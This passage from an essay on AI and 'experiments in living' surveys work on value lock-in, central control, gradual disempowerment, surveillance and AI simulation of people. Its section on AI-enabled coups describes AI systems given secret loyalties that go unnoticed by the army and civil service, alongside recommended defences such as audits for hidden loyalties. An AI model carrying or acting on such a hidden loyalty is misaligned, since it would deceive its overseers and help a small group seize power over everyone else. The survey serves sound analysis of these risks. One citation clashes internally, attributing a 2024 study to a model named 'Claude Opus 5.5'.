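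However, AlphaGo could improve by playing millions of games against itself because Go has agreed scoring rules, which marriages and communes lack. Another difference is that language models learn mainly from what people have already written. They can still combine ideas from communities that have never met, which is how the most successful groups in the Montpellier experiment made progress.

AI can both help and harm the transmission of culture. People have used language models to help revive nearly extinct languages, but the models represent communities with few written records badly, so letting a model edit these communities' texts can make them less distinctive. AI also affects selection, because recommendation systems influence what people see and whom they meet. People in turn influence AI by rating its answers and choosing one model over another. Brinkmann and colleagues think a few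 dominant models could make cultures more alike, or personalised models could leave people with little in common. They regard it as an open question how much diversity is healthy.

### MacAskill's argument that values could last indefinitely

People caught in a feedback loop or governed by a bad measure could still change course if they noticed. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that AI may let some of them prevent any later change of course. Rulers have often tried to fix their subjects' values in place, and his examples range from a thirteenth-century pope's crusade against the Cathars to Pol Pot. In the long run, these rulers have had three problems: they die, they can't choose what the next generation will believe, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their purposes.

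Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might solve all three problems. MacAskill imagines a dominant government that wants its constitution to last forever. The government trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and makes sure that every military and police system obeys it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. Later versions may change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution.

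Rulers might also live indefinitely, as digital copies or through medicine, and most new minds would probably be AIs, whose preferences somebody would choose. New generations have often been the ones to abandon or revise experiments in living, as they did on many kibbutzim. If a kibbutz founder could have chosen her descendants' preferences, they would have kept equal sharing, and nobody would have learned what was wrong with it. Well-meaning parents, not just dictators, could prevent change this way by giving every new mind the best values of their own day.

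MacAskill thinks someone could achieve permanent control in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the 40 after that. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the yearly risk of losing power keeps falling. If that risk stays at 1 per cent, the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first 10 years but only a 22 per cent chance of lasting through the first four periods (150 years). If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each time the period doubles, the government has a better than one in three chance of lasting through ten periods, or more than 10,000 years.

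The main dispute is whether the risk would fall like that. One obvious objection is that societies have always changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins but still comes to rest, and that the causes of past upheavals may run out. Advanced AI could foresee rebellions and natural disasters, and there may eventually be no major technologies left to invent. This shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change. But he also expects a period of explosive technological growth, which a government would first have to survive and which would make it hard to keep anything fixed.

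Enforcing a constitution forever would also be harder than storing a copy of the enforcer. The original AGI would know nothing about the world in which it was restarted, and would have to rely on briefings from the systems it was supposed to check. If it updated its knowledge first, its judgment might change too. And a constitution written for one world doesn't settle every question that arises in another. Even judges who revere Madison and Hamilton regularly disagree about how to apply the US Constitution.

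Robin Hanson replied differently to an earlier version of the argument. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that a power controlling the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so permanent lock-in isn't at issue. That wouldn't help people who had to live under it before then. Competition from nearer rivals might help more, but MacAskill notes that if defence becomes much easier than attack, several powers could coexist without any of them having to change. They would differ from one another, but each could ignore what the others had learned.

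MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good the future might be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Locking in even values that seem right is risky, because people can't tell which of their convictions their descendants will be ashamed of. Mill was among the most progressive thinkers of his time, but if he had been able to fix his values in 1859, society would still consider despotism over "barbarians" legitimate. Some people would nonetheless welcome lock-in if it protected the right values, such as a ban on slavery that no one could ever repeal, and MacAskill observes that it might seem reckless to leave a decent society open to a fascist takeover. A society could instead protect people's ability to revise their values, but that is also a value, and somebody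 would have to enforce it.

Hanson objects to MacAskill's remedy for a related danger, that the most successful culture might spread until no others remain. According to Hanson, MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Its leaders would have to give up that power afterwards, even though they could easily keep it.

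## Would powerful AI favour central control?

People have long objected to central control on moral grounds. Those at the centre have also lacked the knowledge to decide well how people in many different groups should live. If AI supplies that knowledge, governments and companies will have less reason to leave decisions to the people they affect.

### Knowledge on the spot

In the 1930s, socialist economists such as Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that the knowledge such a board would need "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamers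 are about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is idle.

Hayek thought statistics could not convey this kind of knowledge to central planners, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a decision. He therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about the wider economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

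Hayek was writing about how to use resources rather than how to find out which lives are good. But he added that people use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". This is close to Mill's point about coats and boots, because a planner who doesn't know what people care about can't choose a way of life that fits them.

### When headquarters knows what the manager knows

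*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It makes local knowledge easier to move, because software can read old records, learn skilled workers' habits from recordings, and find patterns that nobody on the spot could see. It also lets one decision-maker process far more of that knowledge. For example, a shopkeeper may once have known best which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from sales data.

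They model a business, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and two local managers. No contract can cover everything a manager might do, so a manager puts in effort only if she expects to share in the results. Her share depends partly on what she could earn if she and headquarters stopped working together, which depends on who owns the café.

The three parties divide the proceeds by a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every possible order in which the three could join. In half of the orders, the manager joins before headquarters, so she adds what she could without it. In one order out of six, she joins when only headquarters is there. In the remaining third, she joins last, and what she adds is the same whoever owns the cafés.

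Suppose an extra hour spent getting to know the neighbourhood is worth 10 when the manager works with headquarters on just the café she runs. If she owned the café and worked without headquarters, the hour would be worth 4. If headquarters could direct both cafés together, the hour would be worth 25, perhaps because the cafés could share suppliers and staff.

| Value of the extra hour | Manager owns the café | Headquarters owns both, but can't get local knowledge | Headquarters owns both and has local knowledge |
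|---|---|---|---|
| With headquarters (counts one sixth) | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Without headquarters (counts one half) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Her incentive | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The middle column is Hayek's world. Headquarters gains nothing by owning the second café if only its manager knows how to run it, so the managers should own the cafés. Once the knowledge can travel, central ownership gives even the managers a stronger reason to work hard. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is certain to be better if

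*λ > 1 + 3α*

Here *λ* is the coordination gain, or the factor by which the value of the manager's effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés. *α* is local autonomy, or the share of its value that her effort keeps if she works without headquarters. The 3 appears because one half is three times one sixth. In the example, *α* is 0.4, which makes the threshold 2.2. Central ownership wins because *λ* is 2.5, above the threshold. It can also win below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters a great deal.

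A larger chain needs more processing capacity. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))*

If headquarters can keep track of 50 cafés out of 100, the threshold is about 2.8, so a coordination gain of 2.5 isn't enough to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, the threshold falls to 1.4.

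But AI could also raise *α*. A café manager with an AI accountant, buyer and designer needs a headquarters less. If her autonomy rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in the two-café example, the threshold would rise to 2.8, and central ownership would no longer be sure to win. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge held at headquarters could spread outwards, but expect coordination to matter more where decisions are closely connected.

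### The evidence from shops

Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system in the 1980s that told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its head office, where managers decided what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. The share of the four largest firms rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

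Nearly all of this happened before modern AI. It fits the theory that cheaper information favours larger firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger. But chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheap imports, and a large firm can still let its managers make decisions. The case studies are better evidence of central decision-making than the market shares, but there are only a few.

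Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that favour local decisions. Some knowledge, such as what someone can tell from a customer's face, is hard to record, and AI may do badly in rare situations for which it has little data. Slow communication can also make local decisions necessary. A rover on Mars has to act by itself because a signal takes at least four minutes to go there and back. Local decisions may work better in turbulent times, too. People may also want a human judge or coach, or pass laws that require one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of the technical limits to shrink as AI improves, so local control would depend more on law and on what people prefer.

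Their model assumes that everyone agrees on what the business is trying to produce. That is reasonable for a café but not for a town whose residents disagree about how to live. A central owner could require some variety, as China's ministries do when they run pilots, but it would choose both the trials and the measure of success. The managers at Mrs. Fields also lost the practice of deciding for themselves, which Mill valued most.

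### Agents that bargain for people

Easier access to information could also help societies manage without central control. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, argues this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and his neighbours could settle their differences through private deals if bargaining were easy. It usually isn't, because they have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them, so governments impose uniform rules instead. Krier expects personal AI agents that know their users' wishes in detail to do the bargaining at almost no cost.

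In one of his examples, a delivery truck is about to use a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent sets a high price on diesel fumes, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay a "clean air fee" or take another route. Suppose the family asks for £4 and twenty other households ask for 5p each, a total of £5. A truck will take a detour if that costs £3, but will pay the fee if the detour costs £10. A ban would stop both trucks, and with no rule both would drive through for free. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents can drop the price to zero.

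Bargaining like this could make room for experiments in living. A group that wants a car-free street or an unusual timetable wouldn't have to persuade a city council first, and could pay its neighbours to accept the inconvenience. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model, a headquarters with 100 cafés needs 100 contracts, while 100 independent cafés need 9,900 with one another. If agents can negotiate those contracts very cheaply, independent cafés could get much of the benefit of coordination without a common owner. They would still have trouble with unforeseen events that their contracts didn't cover, which is why ownership matters in the model.

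### Who can afford to be different?

Bargaining favours people with money. A poor family may accept £1 to put up with the fumes because it needs the money, even if it minds them as much as a rich family that would ask for £20. Krier admits this and suggests several remedies, including publicly funded agents and an allowance of computing power for everyone. He would also settle questions such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of payments, though somebody would then have to decide which questions to put to a vote.

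Krier thinks good agents will become cheap enough for everybody, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. A market that the AI company Anthropic ran for one week in December 2025 gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic's Claude models bargained for both buyers and sellers, and one aim, according to its *Project Deal*, was to find out whether stronger models would get better deals. Practical Ecommerce reports that the stronger model got $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part with $100 each, and those with weaker agents did not notice that they were getting worse deals. This was a small market among colleagues, but Krier relies on people abandoning bad agents, which they can't do if they don't know which agents are bad.

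The law also has to say who starts with which right. If people have a right to clean air, the truck's owner pays, and if the owner has a right to use the road, the family pays. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and would start from existing law. The choice may decide whether an experiment in living can go ahead. A commune that has a right to live as it likes can ignore disapproving neighbours unless they offer it enough to stop. If the neighbours have a right to familiar surroundings, the commune has to buy their consent, which only rich communes could afford.

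Krier's scheme could lead to the second arrangement. In another of his examples, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find the price every homeowner would accept. Under Mill's harm principle, people who merely dislike how others live have no claim against them. A market that puts a price on every preference would charge people for being different, unless the law first specified which preferences don't count.

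Agents could hold payments in escrow, and courts could deal with companies that refuse to pay. Deals with governments are harder to enforce because no outside court can make a government keep its word. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage rulers from cheating, but these would help only as long as rulers couldn't switch the auditors off.

Krier expects agents to obey the law first, then the terms of the company that provides them, and within those limits the user. Competition is supposed to restrain the companies, since customers can leave. But someone whose agent has spent ten years learning her preferences may find it hard to start again with another. A single company's offer can also have much the same effect as a law. Krier imagines a health insurer that cuts a customer's premium if her agent steers her away from sugar. If one insurer made that offer to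 millions of people and most accepted, their diets would become more alike. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues more generally that whether a technology's benefits are spread widely or concentrated can depend on the institutions around it.

### Police that never refuse an order

Besides seeking efficiency, rulers often centralise because they want control for its own sake, but they have needed a lot of people to exercise it. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, and many more informers, for a population of about 16 million. With AI, a government could monitor far more people with far fewer staff.

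Police and soldiers can also refuse to obey. On the night of 9 November 1989, the officer Harald Jäger opened a crossing in the Berlin Wall without orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have had to take this possibility into account, and that automated security forces would largely remove the need to. A state with good enough AI might also predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on the government.

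Enforcement of this kind would especially hinder experiments in living, because many of them begin with someone breaking a rule. Amish churches learned how cell phones affect a community partly because some members owned forbidden ones. The fugitives who showed that slavery was worse than free labour broke the law by leaving, and there would have been almost no such evidence if the Southern states had been able to track every slave.

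### Seizing power with few accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Coups have always needed accomplices, since somebody has to arrest ministers, run the broadcaster and keep the offices open afterwards. Advanced AI could do much of this work. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only her. The leaders of an AI company might give their systems a secret loyalty that would go unnoticed when the army and the civil service began to use them. Or a few people might keep for themselves models far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

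Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts test systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable models. These measures would restrict experiments in living very little.

The danger of an AI-enabled coup is hard to estimate because nobody has attempted one. Plotters with brilliant AI strategists but few soldiers or armed machines would still have to defeat an ordinary army. They could avoid that fight if the army itself installed AI systems that were secretly loyal to them. If the coup worked, the new rulers could use the same systems to lock in their values.

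### When states and firms no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody plots to take it. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. Governments and firms also depend on people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight, so they can't neglect people altogether. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to pay for labour.

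If AI does most of the work, governments no longer depend on their citizens' labour. Firms that insist on human staff lose business to those that don't, and governments that insist on human officials fear falling behind their rivals. Tax revenue comes from AI companies instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil money, which have less need to answer to their citizens. The usual remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would keep people fed but make them dependent on the government's goodwill.

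Some earlier communities drew leverage from their labour or their wealth. After emancipation, planters in Jamaica still wanted the labour of the people they had once owned, so freed people could win better terms by staying away from the estates. Kibbutzim with more wealth of their own found it easier to keep equal sharing. A community whose members live on a state payment, and whose work nobody needs, would have neither source of leverage. It could continue only as long as the state kept paying and left it alone.

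The state might well leave a commune alone, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to mind how they spend their days. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which human culture flourishes but loses influence, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America produce remarkable art while remaining marginal in the countries around them. People could then try many ways of life and learn from them, but would have little power to change the laws or the economy to reflect what they learned.

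Parts of the argument are open to doubt. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. These examples suggest that established political rights can outlast economic usefulness, although Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers, and workers have a reason to protect retired people's rights because they expect to retire themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. An interruption would give people more time to prepare, but it would remove the danger only if AI never became a cheaper substitute for most human work. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

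### Could free experimentation become too dangerous?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to want some central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

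Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the consequences. Among eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the police caught 99 per cent of them in time, the other 80 could still destroy a city each.

Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no global authority can make states cooperate, and people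 have very varied motives, including a few who want destruction.

Bostrom illustrates what leaving that condition could involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world at about $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The system would have to cover everybody, and Bostrom compares a state that refused on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. By the same reasoning, an Amish settlement couldn't refuse the tags on grounds of religion.

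Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He concludes that the danger gives some reason to strengthen policing and global government, though other reasons might outweigh it. He does not say that the world should build the Panopticon. He also concedes the main objections from Mill's side. People under constant observation might become "blandly conventional", and a world government captured by a bad ideology "might never allow experiments with alternatives".

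In principle, such a system could suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as building a bomb, and leave all other conduct free. Bostrom suggests designs in which several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could see a recording. But the cameras would also record people practising unpopular religions and having illegal love affairs, and a later government could change the rules about who may see the recordings. Bostrom admits that even a system kept on standby would make oppression more likely. He still takes the idea seriously because a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, while the system would take years to build.

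### Replies to Bostrom

Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend for small actors. This is good evidence against the claim that the danger is already rising, but it is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who worries about a single discovery that might come without any trend. Hanson also notes that lawyers warn against basing law on extreme cases. A hobbyist destroying a city and a permanent world tyranny are both extreme cases, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh one against the other.

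Surveillance could also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want destruction. If such rule doubled the number of would-be destroyers from 8,000 to 16,000, police who caught 99 per cent of them would miss 160 instead of 80. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but a novel is poor evidence of how often this happens.

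Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify those that could destroy civilization and avoid developing them. This would interfere much less with how people live. But the map would have to be secret, because it would also show people who wanted to cause destruction which technologies to pursue, and it might miss a catastrophic one.

Defences are another alternative to mass surveillance. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author accepts that Bostrom is offering one reason among others, but denies that even a pathogen able to kill billions would make mass surveillance necessary, because very good vaccines or protective equipment might be enough. This argument is more convincing for diseases than for bombs, against which there may be no defence.

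Krier wants to replace most central rules with bargaining, but even he makes an exception for catastrophe. Someone who intends to release a pathogen won't accept a fee to stop, so Krier wants the state to forbid such acts outright. He wants the state to guarantee the conditions for bargaining instead of planning people's lives.

Bostrom also lists more modest measures. Governments could track dangerous materials, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs a machine at home. Bostrom warns that these measures would cover only some dangers, perhaps only for a while. But they would hardly affect experiments in living, because people don't need dangerous materials or DNA machines to share their income, give up telephones or bring up children together.

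AI itself is a harder case. Bostrom mentions it as a possible source of black balls, but a community may have good reasons to want its own powerful model, such as wanting advice from within its own tradition. If that model could also help someone design a pathogen, the community would have to accept the same safety rules as everyone else, even if it lived very differently in other ways.

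## Could AI find better ways of living without anyone living them?

Experiments in living are slow, and a bad one can waste years of people's lives. If AI could work out in an afternoon how a new kind of commune would turn out, there would be less reason to let anyone find out by living in one. It might do this by simulating the people who would live there, or by reasoning, as it now does in mathematics.

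### How well simulated people match real ones

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports probably the best test so far of simulated individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 what they knew about each person and told it to answer further questions as that person would. The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

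| Method | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic details was hardly better than guessing the most common answer. With the interview and surveys, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess and people's consistency with their own answers. An earlier version of the study reported a widely quoted figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the model's agreement with people divided by their own consistency, not the rate at which it agreed with them. The comparable figure for the best simulations in the table is 92 per cent.

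The simulations were worse at predicting what people do. In the games, where players could share money, trust a partner or keep everything for themselves, the simulations were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players also leaned towards whatever earned them the most money. That bias is a serious fault in a tool for testing communes. Standard economics suggested that the kibbutz would fall apart, and a simulation with the same bias might have predicted the same. When the researchers trained another model on other participants' choices, its simulated players gave too much instead.

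Even with the interview and surveys, simulated people's answers also varied 13 per cent less than real people's. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an extreme view held by only 1 per cent of real people would turn up in about 0.4 per cent of simulated ones, and people with extreme views are often the ones who start experiments in living. The simulations exaggerated the effects of the five experiments too, typically by a factor of 4.9, although they gave a good idea of which effects were larger. A planner might use them to guess which of two reforms would have the larger effect, but not whether either was worth doing.

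In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on more than ten million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. When they tested it on people whose choices were not in its training data, it predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. Its scores imply that it typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they gave it logic problems, a kind of task they had kept out of its training. In a slot-machine task, it explored uncertain options about as much as people do.

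These results are impressive, but most of the choices take seconds and don't affect the rest of a person's life. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it. That matters more for a forecast about a new way of life than for one about a familiar task, because the forecaster needs some reason to think that old patterns will hold in new conditions.

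### When the rules change

An experiment in living changes the rules people live by, and simulations of human behaviour are least tested under such changes. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) points out that many tests use famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Success in these games shows that a model can reproduce known behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do under different rules or incentives.

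A simulation can also predict a group's average response correctly without predicting how individual members will respond. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a test of framing, the effect of wording on how people respond to the same options. The simulated people reproduced the average effect closely but gave almost no information about which real people would depart from it. The simulations were most informative about individuals for a different effect, but they got the direction of that effect's average wrong. A simulation of a village could therefore be right about average contentment and still not help a family decide whether to move there.

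Simulating a whole society is harder still, because its members affect one another. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that researchers have simulated a universal basic income among more than 10,000 AI agents. But *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that even if each agent behaves like a person, a society of them may not behave like a human society. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on such simulations used "believability" as their main test. A simulated commune might be believable only because it resembles stories about communes.

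Better models will probably fix some of these faults, but simulations will still depend on records of lives people have already lived. Suppose someone in 1830 had trained a model on everything written about Britain's sugar colonies. Planters, officials and campaigners had written nearly all of it, and slaves very little. The model would probably have predicted that freed people would refuse to work or that they would produce cheaper sugar, since those were the forecasts in print. It would have had little evidence about what freed people would do with land of their own, because few had ever had any.

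AI may be able to predict the results of some ways of living better than others. A village with a four-day week resembles lives that many people already lead, so a model might forecast its first year quite well. If the village also raised its children communally, the model would have much less evidence for predicting what those children would think of their upbringing at forty.

### Can anyone value a life before living it?

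Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that for some choices a forecast of this kind is impossible even in principle. The standard theory of rational choice tells a person to compare the expected values of her options, each of which is

*expected value = Σ pᵢvᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of an outcome and *vᵢ* is how good it would be for her. Statistics can help with the probabilities. But Paul thinks she has no way to assign the values if she wants to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like.

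Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, so she does not know what it is like to see red until she leaves. In Paul's view, other parents' descriptions can't tell a prospective parent what having a child will be like, any more than a description can tell someone how Vegemite tastes. Parenthood may also change what a person cares about, so it is unclear whether to decide by present preferences or future ones.

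Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, adds that knowing what something is like comes in degrees. They seem right that people rarely know nothing about an experience they haven't had. Someone who has never been to prison can be fairly sure she would hate it. If nearly everyone like her who joined a certain commune was glad they did, she has some reason to join.

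In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI cannot close the gap by gathering such evidence, even if it always draws the right conclusions from the data it has. To predict how much someone would value parenthood, AI could look at how often she watches videos of babies, but it would have to know what such habits meant in other people who became parents. The prediction would then rest on their values instead of hers. Villiger also considers a "digital twin" that becomes a simulated parent and tells her about it. He sees no reason why talking to this imitation of a parent should be more useful than talking to a real one who used to be like her.

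If the predictions were accurate, many people would not mind whose values they came from. But accurate predictions about parenthood are conceivable only because billions of people have had children and some have described the experience. Nobody can describe a new way of life from experience until somebody has tried it.

Even a perfect forecast would not meet Mill's other demand, that people develop by choosing for themselves. A simulated version of a woman could try out ten careers without giving her any practice in judgement. This matters a great deal in a kind of choice Villiger describes, where two careers may be so different that neither is better, but they are not equally good either. A person can then give herself a reason to prefer one by committing to it. An AI that tells her which is best treats the question as already answered, when it was hers to decide. She could still use AI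 to think the choice through.

### Does ethics have a proof check?

AI might reason about how people should live instead of running simulations. In mathematics, a program can check that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Something similar is possible in ethics once people have chosen their principles, but a proof checker would pass a valid argument for slavery if it started from the axiom that some people are natural slaves. *Formal Raising* (2026) tests AI behaviour against explicit rules and priorities, but acknowledges that such methods can't determine which ethics a society should choose.

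The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. One of several substitutes the post considers for a proof check is to have philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, then have the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian might deserve the same grade, and the grading would then not show which was right.

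Under another plan, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build AIs that reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust those AIs on ethics. But even if an AI forecast exactly how much misery a law would cause foreigners, that would not be evidence about how much their misery should count.

If different AIs agreed that one way of living was better, that would be some evidence that it is, but weaker evidence if they all learned from the same human writing. Aristotle defended slavery, and a dozen models trained on the writings of his time would very likely have agreed with him.

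Queloz (2025) gives another reason for doubt. If the truths in a field fit together systematically, an AI that knows some of them can work out others. Queloz argues that truths about values may not fit together this way, because values conflict. Knowing how to weigh loyalty against honesty in one friendship may then help little in the next, and people would have to do more of the deliberating themselves.

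Bentham's Bulldog's optimism rests partly on the premise that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people can do it without observing the world. Mill would have rejected that premise, and so did a reader of Forethought's newsletter, where the post appeared. The reader argued that evidence can make a claim more or less likely even if nothing could prove it, and that moral progress generally happens this way. On this view, trying out a way of living is the closest thing ethics has to a check, though a far weaker one than a proof checker. It can show that a principle is unbearable to live by, which people may never learn from an argument for it.

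### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which people would first make themselves safe from extinction and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. He says it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AIs supply arguments, and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people make the judgments, at least at first.

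MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with that much time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he said, he would become more doubtful that a correct view exists. He has since become less hopeful about society as a whole. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it unlikely that most people with power would both identify what is good and be motivated to pursue it.

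*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, including Séb Krier, 2025) rejects the assumption behind such hopes, that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. The paper calls this the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without contradiction. It also argues that the evidence is against the axiom, since many disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. It warns that people who believe in one correct answer may feel entitled to impose it.

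But people can disagree forever about a question that has an answer. If slaveholders had never changed their minds, slavery would not have become acceptable. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) likewise argues that if AIs developed an ethics unlike ours, the two would not necessarily both be right, because either could be mistaken. Also, no one has observed people under the ideal conditions that the axiom describes. Leibo and his colleagues go too far when they extend their doubts to what people ordinarily call facts. Doctors disagreed for decades about what caused stomach ulcers, but bacteria were causing most of them the whole time.

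The criticism is stronger as practical advice. Nobody can wait for ideal conditions before deciding how to live with their neighbours, and agreement reached under pressure would be poor evidence of truth. AIs might also converge with one another but not with us. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks how people extend their moral ideas to new cases may depend partly on human psychology and may differ from person to person.

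Even if all ideal reasoners agreed, they might conclude that different people should live differently. A single moral truth could include Mill's claim that no one way of life suits everyone, and people would still have to find out which ways of life suited them.

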